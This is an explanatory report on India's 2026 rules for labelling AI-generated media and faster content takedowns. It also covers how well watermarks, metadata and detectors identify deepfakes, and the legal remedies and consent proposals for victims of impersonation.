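Large social platforms, which the rules call significant social media intermediaries, have extra duties. NDTV's *From 36 To 3 Hours* gives the threshold as more than 50 lakh (5 million) users. Before publishing an upload, these platforms must ask the user whether it is SGI. They must then check the answer with technical tools, for example by reading the file's metadata, and label the upload if either the user or the check identifies it as synthetic. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, an entry on a government information portal, sets out the same sequence. MeitY also now requires large platforms to use automated tools against unlawful content, which they previously only had to "endeavour" to do.

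A large platform fails this test if it "knowingly" permits, promotes or fails to act on SGI that breaks the rules. Nishith Desai Associates point out that MeitY has not defined what counts as knowledge or explained whether a platform could lose its safe harbour for an honest failure to detect a fake. If a detector gives a clip a 60% chance of being synthetic and the uploader says it is real, the platform might label it to be safe. If many platforms do that, genuine footage will carry AI labels and users will learn to ignore them.

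China's "deep synthesis" provisions also require AI providers to label synthetic content, verify identities and prevent deceptive deepfakes, according to IAPP's *Artificial illusion*. India's rules have similar aims, but they make compliance a condition of an intermediary's safe harbour. Under India's rules, uploaders have to declare whether a file is synthetic rather than prove their identity.

### How quickly platforms must remove content

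The February amendment shortened all the main deadlines for handling complaints and orders. The table combines the deadlines in MeitY's FAQs with those listed by Nishith Desai Associates.

| What the platform receives | Earlier deadline | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a reasoned government notice to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
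| Certain other complaints that ask for removal of prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour deadline starts when the platform receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official, not when a user reports the content. According to the FAQs, the official must hold at least the rank of deputy inspector general, a senior police rank.

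The three-hour rule covers any content, AI-generated or not, that the authorities consider illegal under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order, according to DW. A genuine photograph or a written post can therefore face the same deadline as a deepfake.

The two-hour deadline, by contrast, applies when the person shown in the material complains. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual video can therefore go to the platform without first persuading a police officer or a judge.

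A platform that misses a deadline may lose its safe harbour, but a court would still have to decide whether the content was unlawful and what the platform owed.

### One fake video, from creation to removal

Suppose a fraudster wants to sell a useless heart pill. He uploads a photograph and a voice recording of Dr Rao, a hypothetical cardiologist in Pune, to an AI video tool and asks for a clip in which she recommends the pill.

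The tool should refuse, because the clip would deceive viewers about what a real person said. If its filter fails to recognise her and treats the clip as an ordinary advert, the tool must add a visible label and embed a provenance marker. The fraudster could then crop out the label, and re-recording the clip from his screen may also remove the marker.

At 08:00 he uploads the copy to a large social platform. The platform asks whether the clip is AI-generated, and he answers no. The platform must check that answer before publishing. If its tools find signs of AI, it must label the clip, and if they also reveal the impersonation, it must keep the clip off the site. The tools find nothing, and the platform publishes the clip.

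A patient tells Dr Rao about the video, and Dr Rao complains to the platform at 10:00. Because her complaint concerns impersonation, the platform has until noon to remove the video. If the police had sent a reasoned notice at 10:00 instead, the deadline would have been 13:00. Her own complaint is quicker, but only if she finds the video and the platform recognises that the complaint is about impersonation.

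After removing the clip, the platform may also suspend the fraudster's account, but it must preserve logs and other evidence for investigators, according to Vikaspedia's account of the rules. Where the law requires it, the platform must identify him to Dr Rao or the authorities. He may also face prosecution under section 66D of the IT Act, which punishes cheating by impersonation with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees).

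If the platform rejects her complaint, Dr Rao can appeal online to a government forum that reviews such decisions. If the platform misses the noon deadline, she may be able to argue in court that it has lost safe harbour. Neither remedy will be quick, and copies may meanwhile have spread to other services. She would probably have to complain to each one.

If Dr Rao had agreed to let a hospital use an AI version of her in a health campaign, the video would be lawful, but it would still need a label because the labelling rule does not depend on consent.

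### How the final rule differs from the October 2025 draft

MeitY's first draft on synthetic media, published on 22 October 2025, proposed a label covering at least 10% of the content. Oneindia's *India Tightens Social Media Takedown Deadlines And AI Labelling* describes this as 10% of the interface or of the content's duration. On a video 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, a full-width label would have to be at least 108 pixels high, and a one-minute audio clip would need at least six seconds of warning.

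MeitY dropped the 10% requirement and asked only for a prominent label that users notice easily. This is more sensible for a small picture or a short film, where a fixed band could hide much of the content. It is also less certain, because a company could measure 10% but has to guess what a court or ministry would consider prominent.

The final rule is narrower than the draft in that MeitY excluded text from the definition, which spared companies from labelling much harmless AI-assisted writing. But MeitY also extended the draft's special duties from services that let people create or alter SGI to those that only let people share it. NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026) reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, also objected that the final version contained sweeping prohibitions absent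 from the draft. If so, the public could not comment on their wording before they became binding.

Companies then had ten days to comply. Nishith Desai Associates considered this difficult in practice, since platforms had to install detection tools, rewrite their policies and train moderators. On 26 February, six days after the rules took effect, MeitY corrected two passages that had cited the code of criminal procedure but left out the criminal code.

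### The drafts of March and April 2026

MeitY proposed further amendments on 30 March 2026, revised on 21 April, that include a stricter labelling duty. The present rule requires visual labels to have "prominent visibility", and a platform might argue that a large notice at the start of a ten-minute video is enough. The proposed wording, as quoted by the digital rights organisation SFLC.in, requires a continuous, clearly visible label "throughout the duration of the content", so the notice would have to stay on screen for all ten minutes. SFLC.in doubts that permanent labels are technically feasible, because people can remove watermarks and get around metadata.

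The proposal to make safe harbour conditional on following MeitY's advisories could affect platforms regularly, because the ministry issues them fairly often. JurisHour reports that the government issued one on abusive, defamatory, misleading and AI-generated content on 16 March, two weeks before it published the first of these drafts.

The IT Rules already regulate digital news publishers. The most contentious proposal in the drafts would extend government oversight to news and current affairs posted by people who are not publishers, which could include a student who films a flooded street and blames the city council. Amnesty International called for MeitY to withdraw the amendments and warned of "abusive powers" to censor and monitor ordinary citizens, according to JURIST's *Amnesty flags growing censorship risks in India’s proposed digital media framework* (2026).

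The government presented the changes as "clarificatory and procedural". The Global Network Initiative argued in *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* that they were substantive and threatened privacy and due process. GNI's argument is more convincing, because bringing millions of ordinary users under a system designed for publishers is a substantive change. SFLC.in also wanted MeitY to withdraw a separate change on data retention, and argued that platforms should keep data only for specific purposes that they explain to users.

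These proposals seem to have remained drafts. The March text, reproduced in the Government of India's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), leaves the starting date blank. In mid-July The Hitavada's *AI-generated deepfakes eroding social trust* still described continuous labelling as a government proposal. When a minister summarised the rules for Parliament in August, news reports of his answer mentioned clear labels and traceable metadata but not continuous display. Vision IAS was therefore probably wrong to list continuous labelling among the measures already taken. For now a label must be prominent, but MeitY has not required it to stay on screen for the whole video.

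### Was the three-hour deadline only a proposal?

News reports on 6 August 2026 disagreed about whether the three-hour takedown deadline was in force. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) described it as part of draft amendments open for public consultation and gave the current limit as 36 hours. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reported that platforms "are now required" to act within three hours.

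IANS was right that the government had already cut the deadline. It was reporting an official statement of what Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, had told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. NDTV also reported that the cut had already happened. Even The New Indian Express included a social media post in which another agency, ANI, cited the ministry as saying that the time limit "has been reduced from 36 hours to 3 hours". The article's other "proposals", such as a two-hour limit for complaints about nudity or impersonation, match duties that had applied since February.

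A parliamentary committee's report may have caused the confusion. The Week's *Parliamentary panel backs stricter laws against deepfakes and AI misinformation* (2026), also from 6 August, reported that MeitY had told the committee it had "prepared draft amendments" on AI-generated content. MeitY probably gave that answer before February, while the amendments were still drafts, and the committee published it after they had become law. The committee also recommended that the government examine licences for people who create AI content.

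The Pioneer repeated the mistake on 7 August, when Singh wrote in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (2026) that MeitY had "suggested" the shorter deadline. Singh's next article, *Centre directs Meta to curb deepfakes* (2026), published a day later, correctly dated the change to February. A platform that believed the first article and took 36 hours to obey an order would have risked losing its safe harbour.

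### Censorship concerns and the government's reply

Digital rights groups fear that platforms will remove lawful speech because they lack the time to check it. For example, a platform notified about a satirical clip of a state minister would have three hours to identify the minister, understand a joke in Marathi and decide whether the clip breaks Indian law, and it would be much easier to delete the clip.

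The rules give platforms a further reason to remove posts when in doubt. A platform that wrongly keeps an unlawful post may lose safe harbour, whereas MeitY has clarified that removing content in compliance with the IT Rules does not breach the conditions for that protection. Nishith Desai Associates expect the short deadlines to encourage broad takedowns, and a writer for the NALSAR Tech Law Forum, a law university's blog, warns of pre-emptive removal and automated filtering.

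Critics also distrust the home ministry's Sahyog portal, which many central agencies and state governments can use to send removal notices to platforms. The government formalised the portal in a separate amendment in October 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026). The Internet Freedom Foundation, which Human Rights Watch quotes, expects Sahyog to become "the primary censorship tool" because it is fast and involves no hearing, independent committee review or public disclosure. The February amendment requires officials to give reasons, but a platform has only three hours to dispute them, and the person who posted the content may not learn of the notice until the post is removed.

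The government replies that speed is necessary because harmful content spreads quickly. Business Standard reports that people the ministry consulted had complained that the old limits of 36 and 24 hours were too long to stop sensitive material from going viral. A senior official told the newspaper that technology companies "certainly have the technical means" to act faster, and ThePrint quotes the government as saying the requirement was "not something beyond their capability". According to SabrangIndia, the government has also argued that platforms can act within minutes and that its requests account for a small share of all removals.

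These replies answer only part of the objection. A platform can delete a file in minutes, but deciding whether a satirical clip is unlawful takes longer, and better software will not always help. The small share of official requests is not very reassuring either, because a government could seriously damage public debate by removing a few hundred well-chosen posts. The case for speed is strongest for intimate images, because moderators can often recognise them without much research and every hour online adds to the victim's distress. The case is weaker for impersonation, which has the same two-hour limit but can be hard to distinguish from parody.

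A dispute with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, showed that the government also objects when platforms remove too much. In summer 2026 Meta temporarily restricted a video post by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and officials summoned the company's representatives to meetings. According to Singh's second article, they told Meta to remove flagged content more quickly and to change its algorithms to slow the spread of deepfakes and propaganda. Nothing in the reports links the restriction to the three-hour rule. But a company under pressure to remove more content faster is likely to make more such mistakes, and most users whose posts are removed can't get a ministry to intervene.

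The Karnataka High Court dismissed a plea in which X, formerly Twitter, argued that government removal notices lacked adequate reasons and did not follow proper procedure, SabrangIndia reports. The case predates the February amendment, so it did not decide whether three hours is long enough for a platform to consider a notice, or whether the IT Act gives MeitY the power to make such detailed rules about synthetic media.

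## How well do labels and hidden markers identify AI-generated media?

India's rules require platforms to label synthetic media, and large platforms must also check what uploaders declare. Platforms can use visible labels, signed metadata, invisible watermarks and detection software. The first three generally depend on somebody marking the file or disclosing that it is synthetic. Detection software works without either, but it is less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of fakes, and even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many genuine files on a large platform.

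### How the four methods work and fail

A visible label is the simplest method. An AI tool can print a mark on the picture, or a platform can show a notice with the post, and viewers can read either without special software. Snapchat, for example, adds a small ghost icon to the picture, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). But people can crop out a mark, and a platform's notice may not travel with the file when someone reposts it. Viewers may also miss the notice. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found that 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. India's rule requires labels to be prominent, and it would be hard to call these prominent.

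Signed metadata is information stored inside the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A tool that follows the standard records how it made or edited the file and adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Other software can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that the record is evidence of a file's history and doesn't prove that its content is true. For example, a correctly signed photograph of a 2019 flood is still misleading if someone posts it as today's news.

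Metadata is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata, and platforms often discard metadata when they process an upload. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts and found that most of the original signals were gone. India forbids services from letting users remove provenance markers, which could create a problem for platforms whose own software removes them.

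An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice but matching software can detect. Google's version is SynthID, which the same researchers found in files from Google, OpenAI and Runway. Because the pattern is part of the image or sound itself, it can survive when metadata does not. The signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could read survived uploading. Heavy editing can still damage a watermark, and a platform has to run the right check for each kind of watermark.

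Detection software usually relies on a classifier, an AI model trained on many real and synthetic files to estimate how likely a new file is to be synthetic. Detection is the only one of the four methods that can catch a fake whose maker has hidden its origin. However, it gives only a probability, and a new generator may not leave the traces that the classifier has learned to recognise.

Some generators add no hidden marker. Of the ten popular tools that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested, Luma added only a visible watermark. Other companies add markers that some platforms don't read. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not because they weren't checking the metadata field that Meta used.

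Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to add machine-readable marks to its output, with four extra months to comply for systems already on the market. Indian platforms would benefit if those companies marked their output worldwide.

### How often platforms label AI content

The most direct test is to upload AI-made files and see which ones the platform labels. Indicator, a publication about online deception, did this in 2025 with 516 posts on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten tools and checked them after 24 hours. The table compares the two 2026 tests.

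| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled in Rijsbosch and colleagues' test, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram may well have improved, but the tests don't show by how much. In September the researchers used different tools and only a few files, and Indicator found that the device used for uploading also affected the result.

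The four platforms in the September test labelled 36 of 59 uploads, although 15 of the 17 files had intact hidden markers. TikTok and YouTube both say they check for C2PA metadata, but neither labelled the OpenAI files, which carried it.

AI-generated media is harder to identify in real posts, because their makers may have removed the markers. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 by hand, 400 of which came from searches for sensitive subjects such as war and floods. They found 43 deepfakes, using the EU's definition, which covers realistic fake places and events as well as people. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) carried a platform label. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

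The 33% is a rough figure from a small sample. The researchers counted a post as synthetic only when they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which they saw no clear signs carried a platform's AI label.

### Detectors, new fakes and Indian voices

Detectors have trouble with material unlike their training data. *MAVOS-DD* (2025) tested them on more than 51,000 fake and 35,000 real videos in eight languages, and left Hindi and German out of the training data. Performance fell substantially on unfamiliar languages or generators. Detectors may therefore do poorly on many Indian languages, most of which have far fewer recordings to train on than Hindi does.

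*BabelFake* (2026) tested detectors on 399,000 newer fakes, made from recordings of 496 consenting people by combining 11 recent video methods with four voice-cloning systems. Detectors did much worse when a fake video kept the authentic audio, as when someone puts a different face on a real speech. The clips that looked most realistic to people weren't necessarily the hardest for software to detect, so a moderator and a detector together may catch fakes that either would miss alone. All five languages in the test were European.

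Researchers have studied Indian speech less. *IndieFake Dataset* (Kumar, Verma and More, 2025) presents 27 hours of real and fake English speech from 50 Indian speakers, and detectors performed worse on it than on an established set of recordings. Later work, such as *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM* (2026), covers fake speech in Indian languages. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian language resources, lists a collection of fake face videos made for Indian populations with seven manipulation techniques.

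The government is also paying for detection tools. It has approved 13 projects, including Saakshya, AI Vishleshak and a system for detecting cloned voices in real time, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh in Cyber Safety* (2026). Approval doesn't show that the tools work, and they will need testing on generators their developers haven't seen.

### Why an accurate detector still raises false alarms

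Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads, of which 2% are synthetic. Its detector catches 95% of the synthetic files and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. These figures are invented, and the detector probably performs better on new fakes than many platforms could expect.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 190,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Genuine | 490,000 | 9,310,000 | 9,800,000 |
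| Total | 680,000 | 9,320,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 190,000 of the 680,000 flags, or about 28%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags just 5% of genuine files, but there are 49 genuine files for every synthetic one, so most flags are false alarms. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of genuine files, about 79% of flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms would therefore help much more than catching the last few fakes.

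Platforms with a duty to verify uploads will have to handle clips that the uploader says are real but the detector flags as fake. In this example, the uploader is usually telling the truth, unless people who post fakes are much more likely than others to make that claim. A platform that automatically followed its detector would put false labels on 490,000 genuine files, but ignoring the detector would let through nearly all the fakes whose makers lied and left no marker.

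People could check flagged uploads, and Indian officials have asked Meta for human review of suspected deepfakes, according to Free Press Journal's *India Urges Meta To Align Content Policies With Indian Laws*. If the 10 million uploads arrived in one day and each flag took a minute to check, the platform would need about 1,400 moderators working eight hours each. Many clips would take longer, and reviewers would still be unsure about some.

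A more practical approach is to weigh evidence by its reliability. A valid marker from an AI tool is a good reason to apply a label at once, while a detector's flag might only justify asking the uploader again or sending a widely viewed clip to a moderator. Similarly, YouTube already lets creators remove labels that its internal detector applied, but not labels based on more reliable signals. India's rules require technical checks but don't specify an error rate, so a platform could try to defend this approach as reasonable.

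People whose work is wrongly labelled as AI-generated also need a way to appeal. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, found that only two of the platforms it studied, Pinterest and Vimeo, offered one.

### Do labels change what people believe or share?

Labels have a small effect on belief, and some of that effect is unwelcome. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports an April 2025 experiment in which 1,354 people in the United States and the EU each saw 24 social media posts. Half the posts had AI-made images and half had human-made ones, and each half included true and false claims. One group saw no labels, a second group saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third group saw some wrong or missing labels.

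People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the images were labeled and 82.1% when they weren't. But the groups that saw labels also doubted more true claims with AI images and believed more false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have taken an "AI-generated" label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it could be trusted.

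In India, labelling some fakes could therefore make unlabelled fakes and old photographs with false captions more convincing. But the effects in the experiment were modest, and Indian viewers may react differently from Americans and Europeans.

Evidence on whether labels reduce sharing is mixed. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes earlier research in which labels reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that only identified AI content had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. Labels that warned of possible harm were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. India requires only that AI content be identified. Warnings of harm would probably reduce sharing more, but platforms would have to judge whether a post was misleading as well as whether it was synthetic. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other studies in which labelled content attracted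 less engagement, which gives creators a reason not to declare that their content is AI-generated.

Clark and Lewandowsky report in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* that deepfakes can continue to influence people who have been warned about them.

### Compliance in India since February 2026

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of how well platforms follow the Indian rules. The 2026 tests covered some of the same companies but did not measure compliance with Indian law, and platforms may behave differently in India.

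Most of the available evidence comes from the government's talks with Meta in August 2026. Free Press Journal's *Govt-Meta Talks*, citing unnamed sources, reports that officials asked why synthetic videos without proper labels remained accessible despite the IT Rules. Meta admitted gaps in its systems and said it was working to fix its problems with deepfakes, Singh reports. The government told the company to take specific measures and report on the results, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt-Meta talks enter technical phase; Centre seeks action on deepfakes, CSAM* (2026). These accounts suggest that one large company was not fully complying six months after the rules took effect. They give no figure for how much synthetic content went unlabelled and little information about other platforms.

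### Makers who cooperate and makers who don't

Labelling works best when people have no reason to hide their use of AI. If a hospital makes an AI video of a doctor with her agreement, the AI tool can embed a marker and the hospital can declare the video when uploading it. The platform can then label the video correctly even if it fails to detect the marker. The same is true of most adverts, entertainment and training films.

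Many other makers are careless, or worry that a label will reduce their audience. Penalties may change their behaviour. On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would limit the reach of realistic AI content without a label and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly post it (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Creators can restore a post's reach by declaring that it is AI-generated, or ask for a review if they think Meta has made a mistake. These penalties give creators a reason to declare AI content, but only if Meta detects enough of the posts they don't declare.

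A fraudster can choose a tool that adds no marker and lie about the clip's origin. The platform then has only its detector and moderators to catch the fake. If both miss it, the clip goes unlabelled and the victim has to rely on the removal rules.

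## What would a consent rule for deepfakes add?

A consent rule would let people object to a realistic imitation of themselves even if it is correctly labelled, deceives nobody and does no harm to their reputation. Indian law already gives victims some ways to fight fraud, sexual fakes and defamation, and well-known performers have won court orders over cloned voices. The rule would most benefit people who aren't famous and who appear in fakes that are neither criminal nor insulting. How much they would gain depends on wording that MeitY has not published, especially the exceptions for satire and news and the cost of making a complaint.

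### A labelled advert with a cloned voice

Suppose a jeweller in Kochi makes a social media advert with the cloned voice of Meera, a hypothetical well-known film singer, without her knowledge. He feeds recordings of her into a voice-cloning tool, and the clone sings a jingle he wrote himself. The advert opens with a spoken notice that the voice is AI-generated, the file carries a provenance marker, and the jeweller declares the clip as synthetic when he uploads it.

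The jeweller has met the labelling duty. The IT Rules also prohibit deceptive depictions of real people, but he can argue that the notice tells every listener the voice is artificial. If Meera complains of impersonation, the platform has two hours to decide whether an openly labelled imitation qualifies. The police will also have trouble, because cheating by impersonation is an offence only if someone has been cheated. The jingle is hardly defamatory, since it praises gold bangles, and copyright helps little because the jingle is new and doesn't replay any of her recordings.

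That leaves Meera with a civil lawsuit over her personality rights, meaning her right to control how others use her name, face or voice. If she is famous and can afford a lawyer, she has a good chance of stopping the advert.

Under a consent rule, she would only need to show that the voice is recognisably hers. The jeweller would then need permission that covers adverts, so an agreement to clone her voice for an audiobook would not be enough. Even with her permission, he would have to label the clip.

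### What victims can do now

India's criminal law punishes certain harmful uses of fakes but mostly does not cover the copying of a face or voice in itself. Section 66C of the IT Act covers the dishonest use of someone's password, electronic signature or other "unique identification feature", which might include a voice. Section 67A punishes publishing sexually explicit material with up to five years in prison for a first offence, whether or not the person shown agreed.

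Section 66E does depend on consent. Publishing an image of someone's private parts without their permission carries up to three years in prison. But a deepfake may join a woman's face to a stranger's body or an invented one, and a defendant could argue that it doesn't show her private parts at all. That argument doesn't arise under Section 67A. Defamation is also a crime, with a sentence of up to two years, but it requires a statement that harms the victim's reputation.

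Parliament has never passed a statute on personality rights, so judges have developed them case by case. *R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994) concerned a magazine's plan to publish the life story of a condemned murderer. The Supreme Court treated the use of a person's name or likeness without consent as a possible violation of privacy. It made an exception for material from public records and gave officials much less protection against comment on their official conduct.

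Two later cases applied the idea to AI. In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred several defendants from commercially exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and catchphrase, including with AI tools. In 2024, in the case Meera's lawyer would cite first, the Bombay High Court considered services that offered clones of the singer Arijit Singh's voice. It reasoned that offering a tool to convert any voice into a celebrity's without permission violated the celebrity's personality rights.

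Both were interim orders, which judges make to prevent harm while a case awaits trial, so neither fully defines the right. The Bombay court has continued to grant such orders, including one for the actress Shruti Haasan, who asked it to restrain AI deepfakes of her (Joshi 2026, *Bombay High Court grants actress Shruti Haasan interim relief*).

#### The Gadkari order

In the most prominent recent case, Nitin Gadkari, a Union minister, sued Meta, X, Google, two government departments and unknown users over posts about E20, petrol containing 20% ethanol. The posts falsely alleged that he and his family had profited from the government's ethanol-blending programme. He asked for ₹11 crore (110 million rupees) in damages and a permanent ban on the material, according to The Pioneer's *Bombay HC Orders Takedown of AI Deepfakes Targeting Gadkari* (2026). He sued for defamation but also said the posts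 had harmed his personality rights.

On 5 August 2026, about a week after Gadkari sued, Justice Arif Doctor of the Bombay High Court ordered the platforms to remove the posts, which he called "absolutely vile and abusive". Joshi (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court orders takedown of deepfakes, AI images linking Nitin Gadkari* that Meta and Google had already agreed to take down the items on Gadkari's list. The judge also told Meta and X to disclose who had uploaded the material, according to Open Magazine's *Bombay HC Orders Meta, X to Remove Alleged Deepfake Posts* (2026).

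For future posts, Gadkari can notify the platforms directly, and they must act. If a post is borderline, the platforms may ask the court to decide. Meta's lawyer warned that some of the content might be fair, and both Gadkari's lawyer and the judge replied that the case was not about criticism. But a platform has little reason to pay lawyers to defend a user's joke, so it will probably delete most of what Gadkari reports.

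The judge also urged the platforms to create a way to remove such material without a separate court order each time. MeitY had required one since February, when it gave platforms two hours to act on impersonation complaints. It is unclear from the reports whether Gadkari tried that route first. The court order did not settle the matter quickly either. On 2 September the judge repeated it and told X to comply, according to Benwal (2026), in *Nitin Gadkari E20 Deepfakes*.

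The order does not establish a general right to refuse a deepfake. Gadkari's case rested on false and damaging allegations. A deepfake of him recommending a brand of scooter would have been much harder to challenge as defamation, but a consent rule would cover it.

#### Who can use these remedies

Nadkarni places the Gadkari order among a growing number of cases in which courts apply older protections for reputation, dignity and personality because India has no dedicated deepfake statute. These protections help some people much more than others.

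| Remedy | What the victim usually has to show | Who can realistically use it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the platform | That the post is sexual, impersonates them or uses a morphed image | Anyone who finds the post, though copies may need separate complaints |
| Police complaint | Fraud, sexually explicit material or another offence | Anyone in principle; success depends on tracing the uploader |
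| Defamation suit | A false statement that damages their reputation | People who can pay for a lawyer |
| Personality-rights suit | Use of a recognisable name, face or voice, usually for profit | Mostly celebrities |

A coaching company might run a labelled AI advert in which a schoolteacher in Nagpur appears to praise courses she has never seen. The advert isn't sexual, it may not amount to fraud, and it says nothing bad about her. The privacy reasoning in *Rajagopal* could help her, but a lawsuit would probably cost more than she could win. A new right that she could enforce only in a High Court would barely help her. She would benefit more from a cheap complaint procedure and a fixed sum in compensation.

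### Permission to use personal data

Reports about the proposed law, such as the Vision IAS summary, also use "consent" to mean permission to use people's data in AI systems. A data rule would cover what goes into a system, such as the recordings used to train it, whereas a likeness rule would cover what it produces, such as a clip in Meera's voice. How long an AI agent may keep a user's data is a related problem.

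Section 3 of the DPDP Act exempts personal data that people have made public themselves or caused someone else to make public. The Act's example is a blogger who puts her personal data on social media while writing about her views. The section also exempts data that somebody else had a legal duty to publish, and anything an individual does with data for a personal or domestic purpose.

The exemption therefore depends on how the data became public. If Meera posted a rehearsal on her open Instagram account, the Act doesn't protect that recording from a company that copies it. If a fan secretly filmed the same rehearsal and put it online, Meera didn't make that recording public, and the Act may still apply. A song released by her record label is harder to classify, because she arguably caused its publication when she signed the contract. A company that copies millions of clips will rarely know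 how each one became public.

European data protection law has no such general exemption, so a photograph remains personal data after its owner posts it. If India wants to let people control whether AI is trained on their public photographs, Parliament will have to narrow the exemption or override it in the new law. A likeness rule could forbid the jeweller's advert without that change, even if every recording used to make the clone was public.

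A consent rule for deepfakes would also be easier to follow than one for training data. An advertiser who wants to imitate a singer can ask that singer for permission, but a developer training a model on hundreds of millions of photographs cannot realistically find everyone in them. A strict consent rule for training data might force developers to leave out most pictures of people.

#### ANI v OpenAI

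A July 2026 Delhi High Court decision in a copyright case touches on the same practical problem, but the court did not decide whether people must consent to the use of their faces, voices or personal data. The news agency Asian News International (ANI) sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2024 for using its articles without permission, and asked the court to stop OpenAI from storing or using them until the trial.

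On 24 July Justice Amit Bansal refused. According to Srivastava's *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*, the judge found that storing the articles to train a model fell within "fair dealing", a set of exceptions in section 52 of the Copyright Act. He also found that the answers ChatGPT composes after looking up web pages were not substantially similar to ANI's reports. ANI had not shown that the model memorised and repeated its articles.

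The judge also gave weight to the wider effects of an injunction, which he thought would hurt the growth of AI in India and the millions of Indians who use ChatGPT. He reasoned that developing models would become economically unviable if training required licences from many sources (Thyagarajan, *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*). The government's industry department had taken a different approach in December 2025, proposing that AI developers pay royalties under a compulsory licence.

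ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian fair dealing is a closed list of purposes and that an exception for "private or personal use, including research" cannot cover commercial use on this scale. It also points out that OpenAI buys licences from other publishers, including the Financial Times, which would make little sense if it didn't need them. Srivastava (2026) reports in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT* that two judges asked OpenAI to respond and set the next hearing for 5 December.

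Even if OpenAI wins, the case will do little to settle Meera's complaint. A photographer normally owns the copyright in a portrait, and a record label often owns it in a recording, so the person pictured or recorded may own no copyright in it. A voice-cloning company could cite the decision to defend copying her songs, but that would not entitle the jeweller to advertise in her voice.

### Denmark, the United States and Indian MPs

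Denmark has the most direct model for a consent rule. In June 2025 nine parties agreed to protect people against the sharing of realistic digital imitations, according to Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the current bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports. The bill would ban sharing realistic imitations of someone's appearance or voice without that person's consent. It would also protect performers against imitations of their performances.

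Drafting was slow even though nine parties agreed. An earlier version was due to take effect on 31 March 2026, according to *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), a translation from the European performers' organisation AEPO-ARTIS. That version also protected foreign nationals, so it would have covered an Indian singer whose cloned voice was used in a Danish advert.

The earlier drafts put the new rights into copyright law. Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright professor, called this the wrong framework, and Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) records a question asking the minister to explain the choice. Copyright traditionally encourages people to share work in return for payment, whereas most victims of deepfakes want the sharing to stop. India could avoid this problem by creating a separate right of personality, which its courts have already partly developed.

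The United States has a mix of federal and state laws on deepfakes. The federal Take It Down Act (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not cover the jeweller's advert because it applies only to intimate images.

In the United States, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice as well as their name and image. It also allows lawsuits against people who knowingly supply tools whose main purpose is to imitate particular people without permission. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right to control digital replicas of one's voice and appearance.

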